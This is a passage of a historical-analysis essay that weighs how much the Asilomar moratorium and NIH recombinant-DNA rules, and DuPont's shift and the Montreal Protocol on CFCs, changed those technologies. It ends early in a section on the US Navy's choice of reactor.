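Ullrich's group learned on 4 February that nobody had certified the plasmid, but kept working with the bacteria, and on 2 March he confirmed that he had cloned the insulin gene. On 19 March, after the head of his department had consulted the NIH, he destroyed the bacteria. The NIH certified a different plasmid in April, Ullrich repeated the work with it, and UCSF announced its success on 23 May. The announcement came less than three months after the first success, but the group had also put off experiments earlier while waiting for a better plasmid, so the guidelines probably delayed the work by three months to a year in total. Some scientists doubted that anyone could have repeated the work so fast, and twenty years later lawyers were still arguing over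 what had happened to the original DNA.

In this instance, the rule made scientists use a substitute plasmid that was less convenient and less safe than pBR322, which the NIH certified that July.

Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard had a harder problem, because cloning natural human insulin DNA required a P4 laboratory and Cambridge had banned such laboratories. Gilbert and other scientists had founded Biogen, a biotechnology company, in Geneva in 1978. Through its connections, his team moved the work to a laboratory at Porton Down, the British government's biological warfare research centre. The move involved only one team and a particular set of experiments. Harvard's biologists also went elsewhere for less dangerous work, borrowing space at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and at Cold Spring Harbor in New York until their own P3 laboratory was ready.

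Boyer had founded a company, Genentech, in 1976. He had seen projects run into trouble over the guidelines and did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, so he looked for a method that avoided the restrictions. The NIH had written them mainly for unknown stretches of animal or viral DNA, and a gene that chemists assembled from its basic components would contain none. In February 1977 Boyer approached Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, who first made the gene for a smaller hormone, somatostatin, as a trial. By September 1978 they and Genentech's scientists had bacteria producing human insulin. The drug maker Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech, and American regulators approved the insulin in 1982.

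Riggs later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan," which is the best evidence that the rules redirected the work. They changed the method and probably affected which company won, since Yi describes the patents on synthetic genes as fundamental to the biotechnology industry. But the drug was the same human insulin that Gilbert's and UCSF's teams were trying to make. The NIH began to relax its rules within months of Genentech's success, so a rival using natural DNA would very likely have produced human insulin soon.

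### How much time the rules cost

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, judged that Asilomar and the committee were unlikely to have set the research back "by more than 2 or 3 years at the most." He gave this estimate without a calculation, in his foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981. Walters had helped to run the system he was judging. The insulin race suggests that his upper limit is too high, at least for the best-equipped groups.

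Berg's committee asked for a halt to recombinant DNA experiments with viruses in July 1974, and the NIH did not ease its requirements for them until December 1978. Until then, American scientists could do many of these experiments only in P4 laboratories, which were scarce. Biologists studying tumour viruses may have lost four years, while those studying bacterial genes may have lost almost nothing. Fredrickson, the NIH director, wrote that the rules restricted research so severely that they hindered scientists from learning how great the risks were.

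The United States could not have kept strict rules for much longer while other countries relaxed theirs. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the role of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists. In 1974, some EMBO members suspected that Americans were shutting out competitors while continuing to explore their own early results. EMBO still recommended the American guidelines to European governments, and then pressed the NIH to weaken them.

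In 1977 French regulators approved an experiment with fragments of a virus in a P3 laboratory while American rules still required P4. That December an EMBO official told an NIH hearing that the rules were too strict, and the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were doing work that Americans could not. The next month, a joint meeting of virologists in England concluded that cloning a virus's DNA was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself. The NIH put most of the meeting's recommendations into its revised guidelines. The episode fits well with Dafoe's idea that rivalry forces groups to adopt a useful technology, although here laboratories were competing to publish first.

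### The laws that Congress did not pass

Cook-Deegan writes that in March 1977 people in Washington considered a law on recombinant DNA inevitable and argued only about its contents. A federal interagency committee had recommended a law to extend the NIH guidelines to private companies. Legislation was therefore a real threat, as people assume when they claim that scientists averted it by regulating themselves.

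It is less clear that the scientists' openness reduced the threat. According to Time, newspapers had paid little attention to recombinant DNA before Asilomar, then published alarming predictions, and Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings two months later. Without the letter and the conference, Congress might never have taken up the subject, or someone else might have raised the alarm. Pollack had done so in 1971, biologists had discussed the hazards at meetings in Sicily and Switzerland before 1973, and graduate students had pushed for the letter of concern that led to Berg's committee. With so many people worried, someone would probably have spoken up before long, and the public might well have trusted scientists less if it had learned of the danger from critics.

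Cook-Deegan gives several reasons why the bills lost momentum. The NIH added people from outside science to its committee. Biologists showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature, and most came to think an accidental hazard was unlikely. The first cloned genes drew attention to the benefits, and Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, led a vigorous lobbying campaign. Only the change to the committee owes much to the system that grew out of Asilomar.

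The UCSF violation provides a rough test of how much the outcome depended on trust. Cook-Deegan thinks that if the news had come out in the spring of 1977, when Congress was most inclined to act, it might have led to stricter and less flexible legislation, though he allows that an open account of an honest mistake could have reassured people. The journal *Science* broke the story on 30 September. Wide press coverage and Senate hearings followed, but Congress still passed nothing. By the autumn, opposition to a law was strong enough to survive a scandal. Nobody knows whether it was strong enough in March, and earlier disclosure is the small change that might have had the largest effect on this history.

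### Local rules and the Boston companies

Scheffler, a historian at MIT, follows the biotechnology companies that settled around Boston to question whether a law would have harmed the science, as people who are glad Congress passed no law usually assume.

In 1980 Biogen looked for a site for an American laboratory. An investor warned against Cambridge because of its local rules, and the company considered nearby towns. Somerville had no suitable site, and officials in Malden were uneasy about the work. An executive concluded that Cambridge was preferable because there "the battle […] has been fought." The city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and Biogen worked with officials to restore it and extend it to large-scale production. The company accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees, but refused an annual review of its permit, which could have closed an expensive plant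 at any time. The city settled for annual inspections instead. The council passed the new ordinance by eight votes to one, with Vellucci opposed.

A second company, the Genetics Institute, tried places without rules on recombinant DNA. In Somerville, about 200 residents came to a meeting about its proposed laboratory, and the city seemed ready to ban the research. In Boston, residents near its next site also demanded regulation. The company opened there but moved to Cambridge in 1982. By 2024, ninety communities in the region had adopted rules, and the area had become the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

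Scheffler's evidence shows convincingly that companies preferred settled rules to the risk of a sudden ban, but not that they preferred rules to having neither rules nor opposition. Californian companies chose towns that left them alone. Genentech went to South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation, and the industry there grew quickly too. Since both regions prospered, local rules neither prevented growth nor were essential to it. The universities of Cambridge would have attracted companies under many kinds of ordinance. Biogen's scientists, for example, insisted on being close to MIT or Harvard.

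The Cambridge rules were also easy to change, because a company could work with the city to rewrite them. A federal statute would have been much harder to revise. That difference, more than the existence of regulation, is the best argument that the failure of the bills mattered. The NIH changed its guidelines about every three months after December 1978, and it is hard to imagine Congress revising a statute that often.

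### Whether the precautions made the research safe

The feared accidents did not happen. By 1983, according to Talbot, scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of copies of recombinant DNA without demonstrating any actual hazard. The NIH had relaxed most of its rules by then, which weakens the argument that the rules had prevented accidents. Scientists working with EMBO also tested the danger directly by joining the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, to other DNA and exposing mouse cells to it. None of the combinations was as infectious as the virus's own DNA, and most were much less so.

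*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for an institute concerned with risks from AI, found it unclear whether the rules would have protected anyone had the danger been real. The precautions would probably have helped to some extent, but the weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than its designers believed, and the value of partial protection depends on how harmful the organisms are. In Grace's hypothetical example, organisms escape about once a month and safety procedures halve the chance. If an escaped organism causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the harm, but if a single escape would devastate civilisation, they delay the disaster by only about a month.

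Escapes, or something close to them, did occur. In June 1982 a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president took samples from the sewers. The company said the organism was not dangerous.

Grace also doubts that the scientists would have stopped the research for good if it had looked truly dangerous. They tended to regard their own experiments as safe and other people's as risky, and Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had concerned his own work. Many wanted above all to resume their research and keep outside regulators away. Still, neither Grace nor Cook-Deegan found any violation of the voluntary halt, even though it had no penalties. Cook-Deegan counts two known violations of the later guidelines in federally funded work: the UCSF cloning and a deliberate one in 1980, when the physician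 Martin Cline tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without proper approval.

Walters argues that the pause was reasonable because nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm. The episode also improved laboratory habits, because the new methods had attracted chemists and others who had never learned to handle microbes safely. But the research would almost certainly have been safe without the moratorium.

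### How the story became a legend

Asilomar is famous partly because later scientists and officials needed an example of responsible self-restraint. Scheffler, citing the historian Luis Campos among others, calls it a touchstone for later discussions of science policy. Critics of its reputation have mostly objected to what the organisers left out. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, announced at the opening that the meeting would not discuss the genetic engineering of people or military uses. Yi adds that Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and that few participants knew about it. Berg knew and worried that publicity would derail the safety talks.

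The historian Susan Wright gave more weight to a "non-decision," the failure of Congress to regulate private research over a long series of inconclusive committee sessions, than to the well-documented meeting in California. Scheffler objects that Wright still assumed light regulation was good for scientists, and so overlooked the companies that wanted firm local rules.

Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, argues that scholars, including Wright, turned a fairly modest episode in Cambridge into the dramatic climax of the debate and a model of public participation. *Time* had noted during the controversy that the city's standards were only slightly stricter than the NIH's. One cause of the exaggeration was that the historian Charles Weiner, starting in 1975, built up a large collection of interviews and recordings at MIT, a short walk from the city council chamber, and researchers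 have drawn on it ever since. This is selection bias within a single case, because the best-documented events came to look like the most important ones.

### Verdict

The scientists' decisions were not close. Berg's committee agreed promptly on a halt, and the vote at Asilomar was lopsided, although the organisers had feared there would be no agreement. It is harder to judge how close the bills came to passing, because none came to a vote.

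Others would probably have reached a similar result. The British government appointed an expert committee within days of the July 1974 letter, and before the Asilomar conference the committee concluded that physical and biological containment could control the risks. The letter prompted that inquiry, but the same worries had by then surfaced in several countries. An informal halt with no known violations was more unusual, and it might not have happened without Berg's standing.

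No major scientific country ignored the issue, so there is no clean comparison between places with rules and places without them. Smaller differences, such as those between France and the United States or between Cambridge and South San Francisco, affected where some experiments and companies were located but not what scientists could eventually do. The NIH loosened its rules repeatedly from 1978, and by about 1982, in Walters's judgment, the advisory committee had essentially finished its original task. European biologists built a high-security laboratory in Heidelberg, but it was out of date soon after it opened.

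The moratorium and the rules that followed delayed some researchers by a few months and others by up to about four years, and some work relocated. The synthetic insulin gene was a small change that affected the method more than the product. If any single decision could have redirected the technology, it would have been a federal law in the spring of 1977, but Congress never passed one.

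## CFCs: DuPont's change of position and the Montreal Protocol

The rules on recombinant DNA loosened within a few years, but those on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) have grown stricter. Every country has joined the treaty that restricts CFCs, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and manufacturers have almost entirely stopped making them. CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Companies began selling them for refrigerators in the late 1920s, and later used them in air conditioners, spray cans and plastic foam, and to clean electronic parts.

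People disagree about which decision led the world to give up CFCs. Some credit DuPont, the largest producer, which came out in favour of limits in 1986, and some credit the diplomats who negotiated the Montreal Protocol. Others think the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 left governments little choice. Sceptics argue that substitutes were ready by the time of the treaty, so it only confirmed a change already under way.

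### Spray cans, 1974 to 1985

CFCs are cheap, do not burn and are not poisonous. They also react with almost nothing, so they stay in the air for decades after they escape. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone in a repeating cycle, like the one Johnston had described for the exhaust of supersonic aircraft.

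DuPont sold CFCs under the name Freon and owned more than half of American production capacity. Its officials promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat to health or the environment, and they asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont's customers acted sooner. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would remove CFCs from its spray cans, and other consumer companies followed. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, a study of DuPont's strategy, estimate that these decisions threatened up to a quarter of the company's CFC business. In 1977 Congress passed a ban on CFC aerosols, effective in 1978. Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries also adopted bans. Germany asked for one across the European Community but did not get it.

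These bans cost little, because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants could do the same job. They allow a rare comparison between places that made different decisions. American spray makers gave up CFCs by the late 1970s, while most European ones used them for another ten years. American CFC producers lost about 20 percent of the world market and had too much factory capacity, which kept their prices flat for more than a decade.

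CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners, which needed a new chemical. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, DuPont spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. Its scientists found several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to limit the remaining uses of CFCs, and the industry organised to stop the proposal. The Reagan administration, which took office the next year, had no interest in new environmental rules. Around 1981 the manufacturers shelved their research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive." The scientific case for limits also weakened. The National Academy of Sciences had expected an eventual ozone loss of 10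 to 15 percent or more, but its 1982 and 1983 reports lowered the estimate to 2 to 4 percent.

### The ozone hole and DuPont's first decision

In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate on the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every southern spring. No model had predicted a loss so large or so fast. Scientists argued for more than two years over whether chlorine or natural air movements caused it. But the public was alarmed at once, and environmental groups began demanding immediate cuts in CFCs.

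In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated what would happen to ozone if CFC production kept growing by several percent a year, as the company expected. Nearly every scenario led to serious ozone loss. They recommended that producers hold output at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. That September, DuPont announced that it would support international limits.

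Maxwell and Briscoe call this decision "the critical moment" of the controversy and explain it mainly by money. DuPont earned little from the two most common CFCs and had to give large customers steep discounts. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals could match the advanced chemistry and the plants, costing hundreds of millions of dollars, needed to make them. But nobody would buy substitutes while the old product was available, so the market for them depended on government regulation. A rule that bound every country would create that market without giving European producers the advantage they had gained from the American aerosol ban.

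The same study also contains the best evidence against its claim. Steed and Kevin Fay, who directed the industry's lobbying alliance, believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted first. EPA officials were already saying publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up. If Steed and Fay were right, DuPont was choosing between international limits and harsher domestic ones, and its opposition would have done more to change who set the limits than to prevent them. DuPont also asked for much less than the EPA wanted. It favoured a transition of 20 to 30 years and held that the science justified a ceiling on production but no immediate reduction.

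Still, DuPont's support probably helped the negotiations a good deal. Falkner writes that it split an industry that had until then opposed limits together. It also amounted to admitting that substitutes were possible, and producers now said they could develop them within about five years. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough, and they reluctantly accepted some limit on world production, provided output could keep growing. The French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the talks, but France signed anyway.

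The discovery of the ozone hole, which was not an institutional decision, is a strong candidate for the cause of the treaty. CFC policy had stalled for five years before the discovery, and the treaty followed within thirty months. If the discovery made governments and companies act, then DuPont's choice and the diplomats' agreement were both responses to it, and other people in their place would have been alarmed too. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves conclude that the treaty required political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives to line up.

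### The 1987 treaty and the bans that followed

Negotiators agreed the Protocol in Montreal in September 1987. It required industrialised countries to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1998. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, and they threatened to stop buying goods those countries made with CFCs.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, described the outcome as uncertain until the last minute. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua 2023; published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025) retells two of the accidents in his account. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancers removed, unexpectedly overruled opponents of the treaty in his own administration. Britain, the leading European opponent, ended its turn in the rotating presidency of the European Community, so Germany,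 Denmark and Belgium, which all wanted limits, led the European side. By this account the treaty could easily have failed, though Benedick, as chief negotiator, had some reason to remember his success as narrow.

If the Montreal Protocol talks had collapsed, they would probably have resumed soon. On 15 March 1988 an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone had declined by 1.7 to 3 percent over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 percent there in winter. It also confirmed that chlorine caused the Antarctic hole, drawing largely on evidence that research aircraft gathered over Antarctica in 1987. The panel would have reported the same findings without a treaty.

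McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Within days of the panel's report, he and Steed recommended that DuPont stop making CFCs, and the company announced that it would phase them out completely. Falkner treats this as the key event after Montreal. In his view, the panel's findings did not require any particular policy, and DuPont could have insisted, as most CFC users did, that a 50 percent cut was a reasonable compromise. By going further, he argues, the company made a total ban a respectable demand. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had made up its mind in 1986 and was now only moving faster.

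Other producers were close to taking the same position. One DuPont vice-president argued for a quick announcement because he expected a competitor to make one otherwise. A representative of ICI, the main British producer, said that CFCs had clearly been on their way out for some time. In December 1988 the German company Hoechst endorsed an eventual phase-out, after a parliamentary commission called for a 95 percent cut. The following April it set a deadline of 1995, and it stopped production in 1994. The decision was easier for DuPont and Hoechst because CFCs brought in about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue and half a percent of Hoechst's.

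Governments met again in London in June 1990 and agreed to end CFC production by 2000. They also set up a fund to help developing countries, which had more time to comply. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to the start of 1996.

### Whether the treaty only confirmed what states wanted

The economist Scott Barrett set out the theoretical case against treaties in 1994. A country bears the full burden of its own cuts in pollution but shares the benefit with everyone else. Suppose that each of ten countries can make a cut that loses it 4.5 points and gives all ten countries 1 point each. If all of them cut, each is 5.5 points better off. But a country that cuts alone loses 4.5 points to gain 1, so it will not cut.

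If five countries agreed to cut together, each would gain half a point. None would leave, because the other four would then lose by continuing to cut, and the deal would collapse. A sixth country, however, already gets 5 points without cutting and would get only 1.5 if it joined, so the treaty stops at five members. If the cost of a cut falls below 1 point, every country will cut without a treaty. Barrett's fuller model led him to the gloomy conclusion that large treaties form only when members would have done nearly the same on their own. He gave the Montreal Protocol as an example.

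The trade restrictions change the payoffs. Suppose an outsider loses 4 points by being excluded from trade. The sixth country now gets 1 point by staying out and 1.5 by joining, so it joins, and the remaining four join for the same reason. Barrett later suggested that trade measures had solved the Montreal Protocol's enforcement problem. In this version the treaty matters a great deal, because without it each country would have faced the original payoffs.

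The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2007 that American manufacturers wanted an international agreement because they "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives." The *New York Times* had said in 2002 that the treaty succeeded largely because substitutes were readily available. Benedick thought the treaty moved industry "in directions that two years earlier had been considered impossible," but Dugoua points out that he supported this only with press articles.

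The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "substitute". Chemists knew where to look for one. A molecule of CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does much less damage to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which does almost none. Inventors had patented such compounds in the 1930s. But in 1987 companies were producing only two of the likely substitutes, one of them on a small scale, and neither could replace CFCs in most uses. Nobody had tested most of the others thoroughly for toxicity, worked out how to make them cheaply in bulk, or adapted compressors and lubricants to them. Dugoua describes the compounds as already known but new to the industry.

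Some cuts in CFC use were easy. Companies could recycle CFCs, waste less, and stop using them in European spray cans. This helps explain why governments could agree on a 50 percent cut in 1987 but not on a ban.

### What the patents show

If manufacturers already had what they needed, the treaty should have made little difference to research. Dugoua tested this by counting patents and scientific articles that mention any of 14 substitute molecules. She took 12 of them from an industry-commissioned report on their environmental effects, published in December 1988, and two from histories of the treaty. The counts rose sharply after 1987, but chemical research in general might have been growing, so she needed a comparison with similar molecules that the treaty did not affect.

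Her comparison group came from a list of hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have many industrial uses but no connection to the ozone layer. She chose the 28 whose patent counts before 1987 had followed the most similar trend to those of the substitutes. Her first method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group of interest:

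effect = (substitutes after − substitutes before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

The comparison cancels out anything that raised research on both groups equally. She also adjusted for subject matter, using a program that sorts texts into topics by the words they contain. She found about 21 extra patents a year for each substitute between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400 percent over the pre-treaty average of 5.4 a year. Articles rose by more than 500 percent.

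That method treats each molecule as a separate case, although 40 percent of the patents mention more than one. A patent that lists five substitutes counts five times, so the estimate will be too high if inventors began to list more substitutes per patent after 1987. Her second method, a synthetic control, counts each patent once. It treats the 14 substitutes as a single unit and compares them with a weighted average of other pollutants, chosen to match their patent history up to 1985 as closely as possible. The gap between the two after 1987 is the estimated effect: 84 extra patents and 49 extra articles a year, increases of about 135 and 180 percent. As a check, she repeated the calculation for each of the other pollutants as if the treaty had covered it, and the gap for the substitutes was larger than most of the gaps she found this way. The second method's estimates are lower and safer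 to quote, and they still mean that research more than doubled.

Dugoua then looked for signs that companies had done the research earlier and kept it secret. If they had, the treaty would have given them a reason to file patents immediately, before a rival did, and monthly patent counts would have spiked in late 1987. The counts rose gradually instead. Companies with no earlier patents on substitutes followed much the same trend as those that had some, and newcomers accounted for 43 percent of the patents after 1987. Secrecy would also have been difficult, because producers had to test new compounds with customers.

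DuPont and Allied, another American producer, are a partial exception. Both applied within weeks of the treaty for patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably already had some results. But most of their patents date from 1989 or later. This pattern roughly fits Maxwell and Briscoe's account, in which DuPont had identified candidates by the late 1970s and restarted work in 1986.

Pressure from consumers alarmed about the ozone hole is unlikely to be the main cause of the research into CFC substitutes. Dugoua tested this by looking at six substitutes used only in industrial applications that shoppers don't see, such as large chillers and precision cleaning. Patents on nearly all of them also rose sharply.

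The study is good evidence against the claim that substitutes were ready, but it does not isolate the effect of the 1987 signing. The rise in patents becomes statistically clear only in 1989, after the Ozone Trends Panel's report and DuPont's promise to stop production. Both concerned CFCs but not the comparison molecules, so the method cannot separate their effect from the treaty's. Dugoua says her estimate also includes the effects of the 1990 and 1992 amendments and the national laws that implemented them, so it compares the whole effort to control CFCs with almost no effort. The choice of substitute molecules may also inflate the estimate, because the industry listed most of them in 1988, when it was already working on them. This bias is probably small, because chemists had known for years which family of compounds to search.

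Patents on the 14 molecules also do not cover everything that replaced CFCs. The electronics industry had argued for years that it could not manage without CFC-113, a cleaning solvent. Soon after the treaty, companies such as AT&T found other ways to clean circuit boards, or changed the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. Worldwide use of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. European spray makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than the substitute the chemical industry suggested. In Germany the environmental group Greenpeace promoted a refrigerator that used hydrocarbons, and within about three years that design had 90 percent of the household market. Falkner takes these customers, none of whom was following DuPont's plan, as proof that the treaty alone cannot explain how fast each industry changed. He adds that their success persuaded governments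 to accept stricter limits. Air-conditioning and refrigeration firms outside Europe mostly waited for the chemical companies and were among the slowest to change.

Dugoua explains the later amendments by arguing that companies that had to cut CFCs by half learned how to do without them, which lowered the expected cost of a full ban and allowed governments to agree to it. This is a fairly good answer to Barrett's objection. The 1987 targets may have been close to what countries would have accepted anyway, but the bans of 1990 and 1992 were not, and they depended on research that the earlier limits had prompted.

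### Simulations of a world without the treaty

Atmospheric scientists have estimated what the Protocol achieved by simulating the "world avoided," in which producers never faced controls. They run an atmospheric model twice, once with the amounts of CFCs and related gases that the treaty allowed and once with amounts that keep growing, usually by 3 percent a year. The difference between the runs is the treaty's estimated benefit.

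Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, studied only the years up to 2013 and used observed weather. McKenzie, Bernhard and colleagues (2019), in *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements*, ran two models far beyond 2013 and compared the results for the early years with ground-based measurements. In Neale, Hylander and colleagues (2025), *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone, ultraviolet radiation*, a United Nations panel reviewed newer climate simulations.

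| Source | Period | Result without controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chipperfield and colleagues | To 2013 | Antarctic ozone hole 40 percent larger; an Arctic ozone hole in 2011; ozone loss over northern middle latitudes more than doubled, to about 15 percent |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Early 1990s to about 2020 | Sunburning ultraviolet light up by about 20 percent at middle latitudes |
| McKenzie and colleagues | To 2100 | Sunburning ultraviolet light about four times as strong at middle latitudes |
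| Neale and colleagues | To 2100 | 2.3 °C of extra global warming, because CFCs are also greenhouse gases |

McKenzie and colleagues examined measurements in which ultraviolet light stayed roughly constant over about twenty years. This agrees with the simulation in which countries obeyed the treaty and rules out the other.

The 3 percent growth rate is reasonable as a short-run forecast, since emissions had been rising by 3.7 to 4 percent a year in the 1970s and 1980s, but the simulations continue it for too long. At that rate, production would reach about ten times its 1987 level by 2065 and 28 times by 2100. This assumes that nobody would have reacted in the meantime to an ozone hole over the Arctic or to sunburn within minutes. Chipperfield and colleagues consider it "quite unlikely" that governments would have allowed such growth until the middle of this century.

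These simulations therefore set an upper limit on what the treaty achieved, at least for the growth rate they assume. They compare the treaty with no action at all, but they should compare it with what governments and companies would have done without it. In 1986 the United States was probably already moving toward regulation, and the evidence of March 1988 would have pushed other countries in the same direction. The treaty's true effect is the difference between that partial, later response and the actual one. It may be a small fraction of the simulated effect for 2100. The results up to 2013 are probably closer to the true effect, because governments and companies would have had less time to act by then.

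How much credit the Protocol gets also depends on the starting date. The Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development (IGSD), an advocacy group, wrote in *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) that cuts in these gases will delay global warming by up to 45 years. The number comes from a 2007 study led by Guus Velders, which IGSD quotes in a note. It is based on growth of 7 percent a year from 1974, so it includes the benefits of the consumer boycotts and the aerosol bans. With 3 percent growth, the delay drops to 13 to 18 years, and the part due to the Protocol itself was only 7 to 12 years.

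### Violations and recovery

By 2009 governments had phased out 98 percent of the chemicals the treaty then controlled. Enforcement rests mainly on governments reporting their own breaches. But in the mid-2010s air samples showed that emissions of CFC-11, which factories had used to make insulating foam, were rising when they should have been falling. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, put the increase at about 30 percent after 2012 and concluded that somebody must have been producing the gas illegally. If the extra emissions had continued past 2030, the ozone layer would have taken at least a decade longer to heal. Later measurements showed that they had largely stopped by 2019.

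The episode shows that some manufacturers would still choose CFCs if they could, because CFCs are cheap and work well. The treaty is still needed to hold production down, more than thirty years after substitutes came on sale.

HFCs, one of the replacements for CFCs, do not deplete ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the Protocol in Kigali to reduce them as well.

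The last full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next one is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (NOAA, 2026). The ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 Antarctic hole was one of the weakest since the early 1990s, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records because of unusual weather, and NOAA (2026) reported that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

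### Verdict

Judging by Benedick's account of Reagan and the European presidency, the Protocol was probably a close decision. DuPont's managers quickly accepted their own scientists' recommendations in both 1986 and 1988, so the company's decisions were not close in the same way.

Other companies and governments would very likely have made similar decisions within a few years. Hoechst and ICI were moving in DuPont's direction by the end of 1988. If the Montreal talks had failed, governments would have had the Ozone Trends Panel's evidence six months later, and a treaty by about 1990 seems more likely than not. It might have been stricter than the 1987 one. But some companies might have done less research in the meantime, which would have made a ban look more expensive.

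American and European spray cans diverged in the 1970s, which shows that national decisions could change how people used CFCs, at least for a decade. No large producer stayed outside the Protocol for long, so no country's record shows what would have happened without it. Dugoua's comparison of molecules partly fills that gap and suggests that the controls as a whole caused much of the work on substitutes. Governments have had repeated chances to reverse the controls and have tightened them each time. Reversal has also become costly because the world's refrigerators and factories now run on other chemicals.

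The controls on CFCs redirected a technology, leading to the lasting abandonment of CFCs and changing the form of the products that had contained them. This resulted from a series of decisions between 1986 and 1992, each of which made the next easier. DuPont's support in 1986 probably brought the treaty forward or made it easier to agree, but Maxwell and Briscoe's claim that it was the critical moment is too strong. The 1987 signing has the best claim to credit of any single decision, because it introduced the trade restrictions and the first binding limits. Apart from the later amendments, it most likely brought the phase-out forward by one to three years. That still mattered, because CFCs that escaped in those years would have gone on destroying ozone for decades.

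## Nuclear power: the US Navy's choice of reactor and Austria's 1978 referendum

Histories of nuclear power emphasize two narrow decisions. Around 1950 the US Navy chose a type of reactor for its submarines, and most of the world's nuclear power stations now use a version of it. In 1978 Austrians voted by a tiny margin not to start up a finished nuclear plant, and the country has never generated nuclear power.

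### Why the Navy chose water

A reactor splits uranium atoms, which releases heat and neutrons. In most designs, a moderator slows the neutrons so that they can split more atoms, and a coolant carries the heat away. Ordinary water, or light water, does both jobs. It also absorbs some of the neutrons, so the fuel has to be enriched uranium, which contains more of the kind that splits easily. Graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier kind of hydrogen, absorb fewer neutrons and can work with natural uranium.

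In a pressurised-water reactor, a pressure of about 150 atmospheres keeps the water liquid at around 300 °C. The hot water heats a second water circuit, and steam from that circuit drives the turbine. The reactor can be small, which matters inside a submarine.

According to the Naval Submarine League, the group led by Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who ran the programme, worked on reactors cooled by water, liquid sodium and gas in parallel and gave up on gas in 1949. The *Nautilus* went to sea with a water reactor in January 1955. The *Seawolf* sailed with a sodium reactor in 1957, but its steam system leaked, and the Navy replaced the reactor with a water one after less than two years. Soviet engineers also chose pressurised water for their first nuclear submarine, which sailed in 1958, though by then they knew of the *Nautilus*. The Navy would probably have ended up with water reactors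 in its submarines under a different officer too.

### The Navy's reactor becomes a power station

The decision to use the same reactor to make electricity for the public was separate and much more disputed. *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974) is based on the files of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which controlled American nuclear research. Hewlett and Duncan were the AEC's own historians and wrote the book at Rickover's suggestion, but he did not see the manuscript until they had finished it.

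To save money, the Eisenhower administration cancelled Rickover's aircraft-carrier reactor project in April 1953. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, proposed turning it into a civilian power plant. Defense Department officials believed that private companies would pay for such plants themselves. Murray answered that none of the 27 companies interested in atomic energy would develop a large reactor at its own expense.

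The AEC's director of reactor development, Lawrence Hafstad, wanted to spend a few months comparing designs before committing to one. His staff hoped for a plant large enough to compete with coal and expected Rickover to shut out the national laboratories and most of industry. On 16 June the commissioners met without staff and gave the job to Rickover. They left no record of the discussion.

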